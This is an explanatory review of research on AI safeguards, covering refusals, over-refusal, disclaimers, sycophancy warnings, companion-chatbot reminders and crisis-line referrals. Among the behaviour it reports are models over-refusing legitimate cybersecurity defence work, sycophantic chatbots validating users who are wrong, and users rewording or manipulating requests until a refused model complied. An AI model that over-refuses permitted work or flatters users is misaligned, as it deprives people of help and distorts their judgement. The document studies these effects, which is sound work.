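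Comparisons of what people do after a refusal and after an answer need to adjust for what they asked, because people who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever the model does. Users of Koala-13b, an early open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. When Kireyev adjusted for what they had asked, the gap fell to 3 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

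To make the adjustment, Kireyev fitted a statistical model to the answered conversations to predict how likely a user was to continue, given the wording of the request and its risk score. For one of the nine refused *Encanto* conversations, the model predicted a 29% chance. The user sent nothing more, so that conversation counted as 0 − 0.29 = −0.29. Kireyev averaged these differences over all the refused conversations, then corrected the average using answered conversations that began with similar requests. If those users had continued less often than predicted, the predictions were too high, so the correction made the estimated effect of refusal smaller.

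Thirteen combinations of model and user group had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. In the other six, the effect was not distinguishable from zero. The largest drop, 17.4 points (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 28.3), was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. Kireyev's figures imply that about a third of the people it refused would have sent another message if it had answered, while about a sixth did so after the refusal.

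The effect was smaller for later versions of GPT-4 and almost zero for the newest model in the study, GPT-4.1 mini (a drop of 0.2 points, with an interval from a drop of 0.7 to a rise of 0.3). The same arithmetic implies that only 1% or 2% of GPT-4.1 mini users in the study would have continued after an answer, so there was almost nothing for a refusal to reduce. The result is therefore weak evidence that people have learned to ignore refusals, and we can't infer much from it about newer models in general.

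Kireyev's method assumes that, once the comparison accounts for the request, nothing else affects both the chance of a refusal and the chance that the user continues. A phrase in the request that the adjustment missed could violate this assumption. In six of the 13 groups, though, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal between matched requests to overturn the result. A more obvious limitation is that many of the users were enthusiasts and testers on free research sites, and Kireyev warns against applying the numbers to consumer products.

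The outcome also does not directly measure misuse. Someone who sends another message may not be committing a crime, and someone who leaves a conversation may not have given up. In the three largest user groups, both conversations in 77% to 84% of the closely matched pairs came from the same internet address. This means that a person who was refused in one conversation had very often got an answer to almost the same request in another, either before or after. The formula would not count that person as refused for good.

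Most users who continued the conversation after a refusal kept trying to get what they had asked for. Kireyev had an AI model sort about 2,650 messages that users wrote straight after a refusal. In 58% the user repeated or reworded the request, and in 10% they moved on to a new subject. In another 20% they tried to manipulate the model into dropping its objection, while 6.5% of messages after an ordinary answer involved that kind of manipulation.

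Among users of one model, GPT-3.5, refusals appeared to make people 8.2 points more likely to continue, although the interval included zero. Kireyev spot-checked some of these conversations and found that the model had often produced the refused content after another try.

### The case for friction

Supporters of refusals can argue that they stop some people who never appear in threat reports or case studies, because no break-in takes place. Someone furious with a former partner might ask a model how to get into the partner's email, be refused and give up for the night. This person has no staff or plan and may not be very committed to the idea by morning, so a small obstacle could be enough to stop them.

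If many harmful requests come from people like this, the formula underestimates the benefit of refusals. It counts everyone who goes without the model's help as still trying, with a 5% chance of success in the earlier example, but people who drop the idea have no chance. With displacement at 80%, 180 of the 1,000 people went without help. If half of those gave up, refusals would avert 8.1 successes instead of 3.6. People who never ask because they expect a refusal would add to the benefit, but the formula leaves them out because it counts only attempts.

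Kireyev's study gives some support to this argument, because it shows that one refusal can get a sizeable share of users to stop, at least for that conversation. The same may not be true of people with a harmful purpose. Someone with a grudge may try again after a refusal, while someone who wanted a silly story may decide it isn't worth a second try. The reverse is also possible, since the story writer has done nothing wrong and the person with the grudge may be scared of getting caught. Chat logs could help here if a company followed users across conversations and looked separately at requests with a clear victim, though it still couldn't see what they did on other services.

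Refusals may also hinder beginners more than experts. The Russian-speaking malware developer got useful code in pieces, but had to know which pieces to ask for and how to join them, and many of the requests required deep knowledge of Windows. A beginner who asked for the finished program and was refused would be stuck, unless they could find another capable model that would write the whole program. Because there are many more beginners than experts, refusals could still prevent a lot of harm even if they slow experts only a little.

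A refused user might also have to settle for a weaker model, but the formula assumes that any substitute works just as well. Suppose the 720 displaced people in the example find a substitute that raises their chance of success to 6% instead of 7%. Refusals then prevent another 7.2 successes, for a total of 10.8.

Some users who could go elsewhere seem to value the leading models. The operators in OpenAI's June 2026 account evaded a ban on their country to use an American model, even though Chinese influence operations had Chinese models available. OpenAI says it can't tell why. Anthropic caught the Chinese company MiniMax training a model on Claude's answers, and when a new version of Claude came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Copying a model is very different from planning an attack, but MiniMax evidently thought the new version was better than the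 old one.

### What refusals cost everyone else

Some people who give up after a refusal had a legitimate request. Refusing such a request is called *over-refusal*. Legitimate requests far outnumber harmful ones, so even a low rate of over-refusal affects many people. Suppose the 1,000 harmful attempts arrive among a million legitimate requests, and the model wrongly refuses 1% of the legitimate ones, or 10,000. That is about 560 over-refusals for each harmful success averted if there is no displacement, and about 2,800 if displacement is 80%. Refusing might be well worth it if the harm is as severe as a massacre, but unreasonable if it is as minor as a rude limerick.

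Models have difficulty judging what to refuse in computer security because defenders have to discuss attacks to stop them. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American student teams protect live systems from professional attackers and everyone has permission to take part. The three models tested, all from 2024, refused in 12.2% of cases overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the time, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open model Llama 3.3 6.6%.

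Requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. The refusal rate was highest, at 43.8%, for system hardening, which means configuring a computer to make it harder to break into. It was 34.3% for malware analysis, and no requests about analysing logs were refused.

These numbers are probably too high. Campbell and colleagues counted refusals with a program that searched each answer for certain phrases. When three of them read 200 answers themselves, they judged 35% to be refusals, while the program counted 50%. Some of the phrases can also appear in helpful answers. For example, the program treated any answer containing "potentially malicious" as a refusal, even if it explained how to block potentially malicious traffic. That error would be most common in answers about security threats, so the 43.8% for system hardening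 is especially likely to be too high.

Stating a legitimate purpose seemed to make refusal more likely. Models refused users who said they were defenders, or that the task was for a competition, 21.8% of the time, and other users 11.6% of the time. The gap could arise because people explain themselves when a request sounds bad, so Campbell and colleagues had the requests rewritten without the explanation. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suspect that models have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who make them too.

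The models' caution was sometimes reasonable. One student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train competitors. The request may have been innocent, but an attacker could have written the same thing, and the model had no way to check.

The effect of the refusals on the students' defences is unknown. Campbell and colleagues describe a plan to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result. A student who had to rephrase a question may have been delayed by ten seconds or may have lost control of the whole server. Researchers have counted refusals without measuring what followed from them, so the evidence on the harms of refusals is as weak as the evidence on their benefits.

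There is better evidence that users dislike refusals. Kireyev cites Stefan Pasch's analysis of about 50,000 votes on a site where people compare two models' answers. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons, while other answers won 36%. Such votes are a proxy, and some voters may have been annoyed at not getting something they shouldn't have had.

Over-caution about fraud could hurt the people it is meant to protect. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to carry them out. A model that refused to help with anything resembling a scam message would turn away more potential victims than scammers.

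Displacement also reduces the harm that refusals do to legitimate users, since they too can try another model, but they may be less free to switch than attackers are. Campbell and colleagues argue that attackers can pick any tool they like, including models without safeguards, while a company's security staff have to use the ones their employer allows. If so, attackers are more likely than defenders to switch after a refusal, and refusing both alike holds back defenders more. The competition data can't confirm this because they contain no requests from attackers, and the threat reports show that some attackers keep returning to mainstream models.

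Campbell and colleagues want models to take authorisation into account, noting that in real security work it is explicit and auditable. An employer or developer could verify a user's authorisation before the conversation starts, so the model would not have to rely on a claim that anyone can type.

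## Do disclaimers and warnings change what users do?

When a model answers a risky question, its developer can attach a disclaimer saying that the system may be wrong, biased or unqualified. Developers hope that users will then check the answer, or at least hesitate before acting on it.

Medical disclaimers have become rare. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers stating that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models.

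The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. Disclaimers on drug questions were therefore already rare in 2022. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, though it may be more useful to a patient than a statement about the model's qualifications.

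They report a similar fall for medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers for 69% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images. Averaging its overall rate with those of the other three models from that year gives roughly 10%.

Disclaimers were still uncommon in 2026. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models for treatment advice in 19 mental health cases and collected 35,055 answers. Only 11% contained a disclaimer about the model's qualifications, but 85% advised consulting a professional. An AI model produced these counts, and human readers who checked a sample found advice to consult a professional somewhat less often than the model had. Developers differ widely. Twenty-one of the models gave a disclaimer in fewer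 than 2% of answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus gave one in 91%.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was also in this audit, gave a disclaimer in 12% of answers when the question came from a patient, far below the 80.7% that Sharma and colleagues found for mental health. Disclaimer rates evidently depend a great deal on what researchers ask and what they count. Both teams used the developers' programming interfaces, so their figures leave out any standing notice that a chatbot's website shows beside the text box.

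Sharma and colleagues want developers to put a disclaimer on every medical answer. But they measured only how often disclaimers appear. The decline they found matters only if the disclaimers were helping users.

### From reading a warning to acting on it

A disclaimer can prevent harm only if users notice it, understand it, believe that it applies to the answer in front of them and act on it. Suppose 1,000 people are shown a disclaimer: 600 notice it, 480 of those understand it, 240 of those believe it applies and 120 of those act on it. If the other rates stayed the same, a banner that everyone noticed would raise the number who act only to 200.

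Acting on a warning doesn't guarantee that the user finds the mistake. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on how people handle false answers from AI. They distinguish scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A sceptical user may not check, or may look in the wrong place. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few measured scepticism or verification directly. When a warning fails, researchers therefore often can't tell whether people overlooked it, dismissed it, or tried to check the answer but failed to find the mistake.

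### A warning about flattery

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also called the chatbot objective or fair about as often as participants who used a non-sycophantic one. In a small experiment by Bo and colleagues (2025), most of the 24 participants failed to detect excessive sycophancy. A warning could help because users tend not to notice sycophancy themselves.

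Cheng then helped test that idea in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The team recruited people online who had been in a dispute, for example over excluding someone or meddling in another person's business. Each participant discussed the dispute for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that the team had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. The final analysis covered 2,610 people.

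The team randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first saw no banner. The second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human" above the chat throughout, the kind of notice recent legislative proposals call for. The third saw a sycophancy banner, with the warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth saw an impact banner, with the same warning and a statement that such behaviour had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

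The basic banner had no detectable effect on anything the team measured, perhaps because people already knew they were talking to an AI. The sycophancy and impact banners slightly reduced trust in the chatbot. Trust in its morals, meaning qualities such as sincerity, fell by a Cohen's d of 0.18 with the sycophancy banner and 0.16 with the impact banner, and trust in its performance fell by 0.11 with each. People who saw either banner also rated the chatbot as less objective and said they were less likely to use it again for similar questions.

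After the conversation, participants rated how far they had been in the right and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better or change something about themselves. None of the banners had a statistically significant effect on these ratings. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may offer "a false sense of protection", because they change what people think of the chatbot without reducing its influence.

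### What the null results rule out

Before collecting data, the team registered a d of 0.15 as its *smallest effect size of interest*, the smallest improvement it would treat as meaningful. If the answers of people with and without a banner followed a bell curve, an effect of that size would move the average person from the 50th to about the 56th percentile.

The threshold lets researchers distinguish a banner that doesn't work from a test too imprecise to show whether it does. If the whole 95% confidence interval is below 0.15, the data are evidence against any meaningful benefit. If the whole interval is above zero, the banner helped. If the interval includes both zero and 0.15, the result is inconclusive.

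The table shows the six comparisons with the group that saw no banner. Positive numbers mean that the banner had the desired effect, making people less sure that they were right or more willing to repair the conflict.

| Banner | Feeling less in the right, d (95% interval) | More willing to repair the conflict, d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
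| Sycophancy | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Impact | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

By the team's own rule, only two of the six results clearly count against a meaningful benefit. These are the effects of the basic banner and the impact banner on willingness to repair the conflict. The basic banner's effect on feeling right is borderline, and the other three results are inconclusive. With about 650 people in each group, the intervals extend roughly 0.11 either side of the estimate, so the experiment could rule out a meaningful benefit only if a banner's estimated benefit was below about 0.04. Groups four times as large would make the intervals half as wide.

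One could also argue that 0.15 is too demanding. Showing a banner to millions of people costs almost nothing, so a developer might be glad of an effect half that size. The experiment is good evidence that these banners don't have large benefits, but it leaves open whether they have small ones.

The gap between perception and influence is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The two sycophancy warnings reduced ratings of objectivity by 0.11 and the feeling of being right by 0.08 and 0.09. Only the change in objectivity was statistically significant, but the estimates are close, and Ibrahim and colleagues do not report testing whether they differ. The warnings may have had weak effects on every measure, with some just large enough to detect.

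Everyone in the experiment used the sycophantic chatbot, so we also can't tell how much of its influence the warnings removed. An effect of d = 0.09 might mean they removed a tenth of the harm or half of it. Measuring this would have required a fifth group using a chatbot that didn't take sides. The experiment didn't track whether participants later apologised.

People who saw the warnings also said they were less likely to go back to the chatbot for similar advice. If they do go back less often, the warnings would reduce harm even if they did nothing to protect people during a conversation. To test this, a company would have to record how often people return.

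### A warning about political persuasion

Three months later, Orchinik and Rand (2026) reported a more encouraging result in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Participants gave their opinion on a political question before and after talking with a model that was trying to change it. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy. In the other, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 topics chosen at random.

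Before the conversation, some participants read a paragraph of about 50 words. It explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. In the experiment with Grok, a third group also learned which side the model would argue for.

The housing experiment measured opinion on a 100-point scale that combined four attitude questions with a choice between two organisations to receive a $100 donation. The warning reduced the model's effect by 1.81 points (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 2.89). In the experiment with Grok, the general warning reduced the effect by 3.23 points and the more specific one by 3.50. The confidence interval for the general warning just included zero, and the difference between the two warnings was far too small to distinguish from chance.

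Orchinik and Rand combined the results and estimated that warnings cut the change in opinion by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 59%. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI as a whole. The flattery banners had nearly the opposite effect, since they reduced trust in the chatbot but did not reliably reduce its influence.

The 48% figure is probably less certain than its narrow interval suggests. When Orchinik and Rand averaged points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced the movement in opinions by 2.06 points. Opinions in the groups without a warning moved by 8.42 points on average, so this is a reduction of about a quarter. The two methods weight the topics differently. When the unwarned group happens to move a lot on a topic, the warning looks more effective and the percentage is more precise, so averaging percentages also tends to favour that topic. Both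 methods show a clear reduction, so the experiments are good evidence that the warning worked, whether the true figure is a quarter or a half.

Participants answered the questions immediately after the conversation, so we don't know how long the protection lasts. Some may also have reported smaller changes because the warning made them reluctant to admit that a machine had persuaded them. This would affect the donation less than a rating, but Orchinik and Rand report only the combined result.

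### General notices and specific ones

Most people see warnings that are much vaguer than the paragraph about persuasion. A typical notice says that the chatbot can make mistakes, but not which kind or when. Blanchard and colleagues concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues, for example, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses, and a notice that it can make mistakes didn't change how far they followed its advice. Spearing and colleagues found that a warning about the source of the information made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

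Results were better when people learned where a system tends to fail. Cabrera and colleagues gave people descriptions of an AI system's typical errors in three kinds of task, and those people became better at spotting wrong answers and at judging when to rely on the system. People who know which type of case a system handles badly can focus their checking there, while people who know only that it is sometimes wrong have to check everything or nothing.

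Links to sources also tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, because they make checking easier. Explanations were less helpful. In one experiment in the review, they made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because an explained answer feels complete even if it is no easier to check.

Companies may have reasons besides changing behaviour to keep general notices, such as limiting their legal liability, though Blanchard and colleagues doubt that the notices give much protection. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

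### Older users in China

In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 200 adults in China aged 60 or over screenshots of a chatbot answering two everyday questions, one about travel or services and one about sleep and tiredness. Half of them, chosen at random, also saw two things below each answer: a row of labels that appeared to identify sources, and a short message that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for them, with advice to check authoritative sources and consult a professional where appropriate.

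People who saw the additions reported a stronger intention to check the answers, averaging 4.72 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.41 in the other group. The difference is about half a standard deviation, several times larger than any effect in the flattery experiment. This group also rated the chatbot as slightly less trustworthy, and found the answers no harder to read or understand.

The evidence on behaviour is weaker. After each scenario, all participants could open a panel with more information about sources. In the group that saw the additions, 42% opened it at least once, compared with 27% of the others. The odds ratio, adjusted for differences between the groups, was 1.76, but its confidence interval of 0.95 to 3.27 just includes no effect. Willingness to act directly on the advice did not fall significantly either.

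Opening a panel is a small step towards checking an answer. Yu and colleagues treat it as a sign of curiosity about sources, not as proof that people would consult a doctor or compare websites. The answers in the screenshots were also deliberately cautious, so participants had no dangerous error to catch. The trial shows that an inexpensive change to the screen can make older people more willing to check, but it does not show how many would check or how many mistakes they would find.

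The source labels had names such as "authoritative source A" and did not correspond to real references. Yu and colleagues chose generic labels to avoid implying that anyone had verified the information. But in a real product, a label like that might reassure people about an answer that no real source supports. The trial tested the labels and the message together, so it can't show which of them made people more willing to check.

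### Could a disclaimer increase trust?

People might trust a chatbot more when it admits its limits, because it might seem more honest. Todkar (2026) calls this a "transparency paradox" in *The Transparency Trap*. In the study, 52 people rated short passages on finance, medicine and AI, some with a disclaimer and some without. One participant wrote that the disclaimer increased their confidence in the information because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations.

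The evidence for the paradox consists of comments like this one. The reported results compare trust across topics such as medicine and finance, not between passages with and without a disclaimer, so they can't show whether disclaimers raised or lowered trust. Participants also read prepared passages rather than using a chatbot.

Todkar also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion. The average rating was 3.12 for passages with no disclaimer and between 3.23 and 3.40 for passages with one. People were evidently willing to report being influenced by a disclaimer they had not seen, which is a good reason to distrust any study that asks users whether a warning affected them.

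The larger experiments give the idea little support. Both sycophancy warnings lowered trust in the chatbot, as did the additions that Yu and colleagues tested. Some people may still trust a chatbot more after seeing a disclaimer. Researchers could look for them by asking the same people how much they trust the chatbot before and after they see a disclaimer, with a comparison group that never sees one.

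### Why some warnings work better than others

People may find it much easier to follow a warning that supports their existing opinion than one that challenges it. In the political experiments, the model argued against the participant's opinion unless that opinion was near the middle of the scale, so most people who took the warning seriously could keep the view they already had. The sycophantic chatbot took the user's side, so users who took the flattery banners seriously had to consider that they might owe somebody an apology.

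Another political experiment fits this explanation. Marvel and Ju, whom Ibrahim and colleagues cite, found in 2026 that warnings did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. The topic was the same as in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, but the AI agreed with its users. A proper test of the explanation would use the same topic and a similar warning, and vary only whether the chatbot agrees or argues.

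Ibrahim and colleagues offer other explanations. Users may accept that flattery affects people in general but doubt that it affects them, a pattern psychologists call the third-person effect. Flattery may also work through feelings that a warning does not change. Participants felt just as understood and cared for by the chatbot whether or not a banner appeared above it. Similarly, earlier research on flattery between people found that compliments can influence behaviour even when the listener recognises them as insincere.

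PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes a simulation by MIT researchers in which a chatbot could lead even perfectly rational users into false beliefs just by choosing which truths to mention. Telling the simulated users that the chatbot might be sycophantic helped only partly, because they didn't know how strongly it was biased and so couldn't fully correct for it. A warning can therefore fail even when the user isn't careless, though real people may go wrong in quite different ways.

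Factual errors should be easier to deal with than bad personal advice, because a warning can direct users to a pharmacist or a website where they can check, for example, the dose of a drug. A warning about personal advice, such as whether it was right to leave a friend off a guest list, often leaves users with only their own judgement, which the chatbot may already have influenced. But the result with medical students suggests that being able to check an answer is not enough when the warning is vague.

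It is harder to say whether timing matters, because the warnings shown at different times also differed in wording, length and subject. Participants read the political warning before the conversation, the flattery banners stayed on the screen throughout, and the message to older adults appeared under each answer. Todkar compared small print, bold text and a banner at the top, and found no significant difference in how much influence people reported, but the flaw in that measure makes the result uninformative.

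Repetition may matter more than any of these. In every experiment that included a conversation, participants had only one and saw one warning, whereas a regular user might see the same notice hundreds of times. Research on other kinds of warning has found that people stop noticing messages they see repeatedly. If the same happens with chatbots, the experiments overestimate how well a permanent notice works, and a disclaimer in 91% of answers might do less good than one that appears only when the risk is high.

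### When the AI is right

A warning can also do harm if it makes people ignore good advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people AI advice on 30 kinds of decisions. Most experts surveyed alongside the study expected the advice to push people further towards their initial leanings. On average it moved them away from those leanings, even though the model measurably flattered users and favoured arguments for their side. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this shift, but in general the useful information in the advice outweighed the flattery.

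The model in that experiment was about as sycophantic as other leading models, while Ibrahim and colleagues had instructed theirs to take the user's side, so their experiment is closer to a worst case. With an ordinary chatbot, a warning may prevent less harm and more often discourage people from taking good advice. Orchinik and Rand similarly note that they have not tested their own warning on beneficial persuasion, such as talking someone out of a conspiracy theory.

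The balance between a warning's benefits and harms depends on how often the model is wrong. Imagine that a general warning leads people to reject 30% of all answers, right or wrong. If the model makes mistakes in 5% of 1,000 answers, the warning prevents people from acting on 15 wrong answers and makes them reject 285 right ones. As models become more accurate, people will reject more right answers for each wrong one, unless the warning can direct their doubts to the answers most likely to be wrong. Initially rejecting a right answer does little damage if the user then checks and accepts it. A good trial would therefore include both right and wrong answers and record who checked them, as well as what people decided.

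## Do reminders and crisis-line referrals protect vulnerable users?

Most warnings are meant for all users, but two measures are meant for people who are lonely, distressed or suicidal: repeated reminders that the chatbot is not human, and referrals to a crisis line when someone mentions suicide. New York and California now require versions of both for companion chatbots, which can act as a friend or partner over many conversations.

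### Reminders every three hours

New York's rule, the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires operators to tell every user that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The opening notice is required no more than once a day.

California's law, SB 243, is narrower. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires a notice that the chatbot isn't human for adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. Users whom the operator knows to be minors must be reminded of this, and told to take a break, at least every three hours. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) describes an earlier draft that would have reminded everyone.

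The Committee's analysis presents the reminders as a response to worries that AI companions are addictive and harm users' mental health and relationships. It describes the death by suicide of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, the New York legislator Alex Bores says that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it like a human, and that the reminder "interrupts that process".

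Many heavy users will rarely see a periodic reminder. Someone in New York who talks to a companion for two hours every evening gets the opening notice each day but never reaches the three-hour mark. A 15-year-old in California with the same habit must be told at some point that the chatbot is AI, but may never be reminded to take a break.

### Could a reminder make things worse?

In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that reminding users that a chatbot is not human may be ineffective or even harmful. The Independent and other newspapers covered their opinion paper, "Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky". They reasoned from related research and did not test any reminders.

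UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* starts from studies of people who became strongly attached to chatbots while knowing that they weren't human. If ignorance doesn't cause the attachment, reminding them won't help. The paper argues that a reminder might even strengthen the bond. People confide in a chatbot partly because a machine won't judge or tease them, and confiding tends to increase emotional closeness.

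These two points are in tension, because a reminder that tells users nothing new shouldn't make them confide more either. It could still have that effect by bringing to mind something they know but aren't thinking about. But Bores expects reminders to weaken attachment in the same way, so the evidence that users already know doesn't refute him. A test would have to measure how users' feelings and behaviour change after a reminder.

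The risk of distress is a stronger objection. Researchers have described a "bittersweet paradox" in which people take comfort from a companion chatbot but are sad that it isn't human. A reminder could make an isolated person feel more alone. In an interview with Higley (2026, *Ask the expert*), Campos-Castillo raises the extreme possibility that a user might become suicidal in the hope of joining the chatbot in its own reality. Two teenagers who died had written a phrase from an online community about "shifting" to alternate realities. Campos-Castillo says it is unclear whether this interest led to risky chatbot use or other troubles caused both. The cases are a reason to take the danger seriously, but they don't show that a reminder has ever made a user suicidal.

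Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on the timing and wording of reminders, not an end to them. They think a reminder may do less harm in a calm conversation than when someone is describing their loneliness. A reminder on a fixed timer could arrive at either moment. But New York's rule sets only a maximum interval, so an operator could send the reminder early, at a calmer moment.

No published trial appears to have tested repeated reminders on users of companion chatbots. The "This chatbot is AI" banner had no detectable effect, but it appeared in a single conversation about a personal dispute, which is very different from months of attachment to a chatbot.

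The closest experiment is *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), in which people spent three weeks either chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, among the 183 participants, chatting had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. But people who wanted more social connection saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported that it had a greater effect on their interactions with other people.

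This gives some support to the idea behind the reminders, since making a companion seem less human might reduce its influence. But that influence could be good as well as bad. The researchers also did not randomise how human the chatbot seemed, so some other trait may have led people both to see it as human and to report larger effects.

California's law doesn't require operators to send adults periodic reminders, so operators could test the reminders by randomly assigning adult users to get them or not, then comparing distress, dependence and time spent chatting. New York requires reminders, but operators there could still compare different wordings and shorter intervals.

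### When a user declines a referral

Both states also require companion chatbots to refer suicidal users of any age to a crisis service. N.Y. General Business Law's *Prohibitions and requirements* gives 988, the American suicide and crisis line, as an example. A referral can prevent a death only if the system recognises the danger, the user contacts the service as a result, and the service helps.

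Chatbots now reliably take the first step of recommending outside help, at least when the user is explicit about suicidal thoughts. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026. Each conversation began with a statement of suicidal thoughts, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act that day. The chatbots recommended outside help in every conversation, and in 99.7% of them they did so in the first reply.

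The simulated user then declined, saying things like "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." If the next reply still recommended outside help, the user declined again, up to ten times. The chatbot was still recommending help after the tenth refusal in 698 conversations and had stopped by then in the other 1,852. The user then changed the subject to medieval history, to see whether the chatbot would return to the referral.

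Chatbots varied widely in how long they kept up a recommendation after users refused it. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash persisted through an average of 9.94 refusals. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01, so it almost always stopped after the first. In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

How persistently a chatbot refers someone to help is a poor measure of how well it looks after them. When users refused a referral, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about their safety in 2% of its replies, while Claude Opus 5.5 asked every time and returned to the referral in 76% of conversations after the subject changed. However, chatbots that stopped referring sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Suicide prevention courses teach people to connect the person with help rather than become their main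 support.

These results don't show what a suicidal person would do, because no people took part and the scripted user gave the same refusals whatever the chatbot replied. A real person might give in after the third recommendation, or leave because the chatbot kept repeating itself. Nepal and colleagues say that nobody has tested which kind of reply best encourages people to seek help. They also tested the chatbots without extra instructions through OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many companies' models, so consumer apps may behave differently.

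One finding suggests that chatbots could respond better to users who refuse to seek help by asking what is stopping them. Of 8,818 replies that urged these users to get help, only 2% asked this. An earlier trial tested the question on people in distress.

### Do people contact the crisis line?

Koko is an online platform where people help one another with stressful situations. In 2017, its software flagged posts by 1,580 new users as signs of a possible crisis, with human moderators checking the uncertain cases. All of these users saw a list of crisis services. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (2019), Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested whether a short addition would get more people to use the list.

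Koko randomly assigned users to two groups when they joined. It asked those in the treatment group how likely they were to use the crisis services, and only 22% said "very likely". Those who gave any other answer could choose from a menu of common worries and read a brief response to each. Someone afraid the crisis line would call the police, for instance, read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases. The most common reason for reluctance was "I just want to chat", which is close to what Nepal's simulated user said.

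About 11 hours later, 48.9% of the treatment group and 39.8% of the comparison group said they had used a crisis service. This is encouraging for an addition that is so easy to make, but only 41% of participants answered the follow-up question. If none of the people who didn't answer had used a service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%.

The answers may also be unreliable. Of the people who had told Koko they weren't in crisis and who answered the follow-up, 41% said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some of them had been in crisis after all. Or people may have said yes because it seemed the right answer to give.

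The trial tested whether an improved referral works better than a plain one. It can't show what a plain referral achieves, because both groups saw the list, and some of the 39.8% would have contacted a service without the list.

A Dutch trial inspired by Koko's was less encouraging. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) studied 1,222 visitors to a helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts and said they were unlikely to get in touch. The team asked them why they were reluctant. Half then read a message that addressed their particular worry, with quotations from counsellors and someone who had sought help, and the other half read general advice.

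At the end, participants could press a button marked "helpline" or "exit". Of the 772 who finished, 33.1% of those who got the tailored message chose the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the others (odds ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.18). Koko's result is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 1.45, so the Dutch trial is good evidence against a benefit that large, at least for immediate clicks.

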